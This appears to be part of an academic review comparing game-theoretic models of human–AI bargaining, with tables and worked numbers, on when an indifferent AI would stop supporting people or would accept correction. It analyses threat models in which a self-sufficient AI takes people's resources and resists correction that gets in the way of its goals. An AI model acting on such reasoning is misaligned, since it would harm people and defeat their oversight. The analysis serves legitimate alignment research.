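AI might make the economy so productive that people would need only a small fraction of its output. Mohseni agrees that supporting them would then take relatively little, but replies that a fully independent AI with no concern for people would still lose something with every unit of output it left them.

Growth helps people more while the AI still needs them. If s rose to 20, people would need only 5% of the resources to match their old standard of living, which is less than the 10% that keeps them productive. Even an AI with all the bargaining power would therefore have to leave them better off than before. Their payoff would be about 0.86, and exchange would keep working until θ reached 0.9. Growth would also lower the alignment required later. If κ were 100 and s were 50, people would need 2% of the resources, which would be worth 2 units to the AI, and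 the lower bound on α would be 0.76 again instead of 0.97. This depends on whether people's needs shrink as fast as the AI's uses for resources grow, and technology can reduce how much land, food and energy a person needs only up to a point.

If Barnett is right and an AI that didn't need people left them alone, the partnership would end, but people wouldn't fall below their baseline. Mohseni accepts this, but an AI with insatiable goals would still compete with people for resources.

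He adds that people may want to be able to correct the AI as well as to live comfortably. Even an AI with modest goals would then need some concern for them before it would accept correction, because correction gets in the way of its goals. The more effective the correction, the more concern it would need. This result assumes that no amount of wealth could make up for losing all control, which someone who would happily trade control for comfort needn't accept.

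### Rules and their enforcers

Law might protect people once bargaining no longer can. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI develop together under rules. Mohseni replies that someone has to enforce the rules. If people enforce them, the rules last only as long as people can impose serious consequences on an AI that breaks them. If another AI enforces them, their protection depends on how much that AI cares about people. And if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, people are bargaining with whoever controls it, who may not care about them either.

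His reply leaves out the possibility that AIs might enforce such rules for selfish reasons. Hanson and Assadi suggest AIs could protect people's property because they rely on the same rules to protect their own. An AI would then lose more by breaking those rules as AIs grew more powerful, so γ needn't shrink towards zero. Most of Mohseni's results treat all AIs as one party, which excludes this possibility. The suggestion still fails if the AIs can agree on rules that leave people out.

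### What the model takes for granted

Mohseni proves what follows if AI becomes independent of people, but he assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will become more independent, bargain better, have less to fear from people, and be able to do them more harm.

These assumptions are plausible, but the timing is very uncertain. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could run its own supply chain. New kinds of work for people might also keep appearing. *No Last Mile*, for example, describes an economy in which AI always needs fresh human data and labour keeps about 6% of income. If AI would also lose 6% of its output without people, θ would never rise above 0.94. A 6% share wouldn't be enough for people who needed a fifth of the resources, but it would be if technology made resources about 17 times as productive in their hands and 6% also kept them working.

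People can fall below the baseline without going extinct. The model has no subsistence level, and keeping 95% of what people had before AI counts as a failure, just as keeping nothing does. In the table's worst case, people keep half of their old payoff. The condition on θ doesn't imply that an AI would take everything. That would require further assumptions about how much people would lose if the talks failed.

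### The same bargain, judged twice

Thompson calls his conclusions optimistic, while Mohseni argues that a partnership with a far more capable AI can't last unless the AI cares about people. Much of this disagreement comes from their different assumptions and definitions of success.

| | Thompson | Mohseni |
|---|---|---|
| What an indifferent AI wants | What people produce | Human help while it is useful, and the resources people use |
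| Replacing people | Not an option | Pays once the AI is independent enough |
| A good result for people | They avoid losing everything | They are better off than before AI |
| Effect of the AI's patience | It leaves people enough to keep producing | It can hold out for better terms |

If an AI could make half of its output alone and has all the bargaining power, it leaves people a tenth of the resources when x̄ is 0.1 and s is 5. It then makes 0.9κ, instead of the 0.5κ it would make without them. Thompson and Mohseni would agree that the AI does this, but Thompson would see a rational autocrat that keeps its subjects alive and working because it profits from them, while Mohseni would see a failed partnership, because people's payoff has fallen from 0.63 to 0.39.

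They diverge when θ rises to 0.95. The AI can then make 0.95κ alone but only 0.9κ if it supports people, so it stops supporting them. This can't happen in Thompson's games, where the zinc exists only if people produce it. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that the AI will have a lasting interest in their output, since its computing power has better uses than making zinc. But this shows only that θ is below 1, and the AI will support people only if θ is below 0.9.

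Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI and thinks it would have little reason to steal. Mohseni considers a self-sufficient AI with insatiable goals the most dangerous kind, because it no longer needs people but still wants their land and energy. He would agree with Thompson if the AI's wants were modest.

According to Thompson, an AI takes everything only if it has no patience and people can neither punish it nor leave. Once AIs no longer need people, leaving doesn't help, because rival AIs won't bid for them. The AI's patience doesn't protect people either, because it has no future human output to preserve. Punishment could still work, but with these numbers people would have to be able to destroy more than 15% of the AI's output when θ is 0.95, and more than 20% when θ reaches 1.
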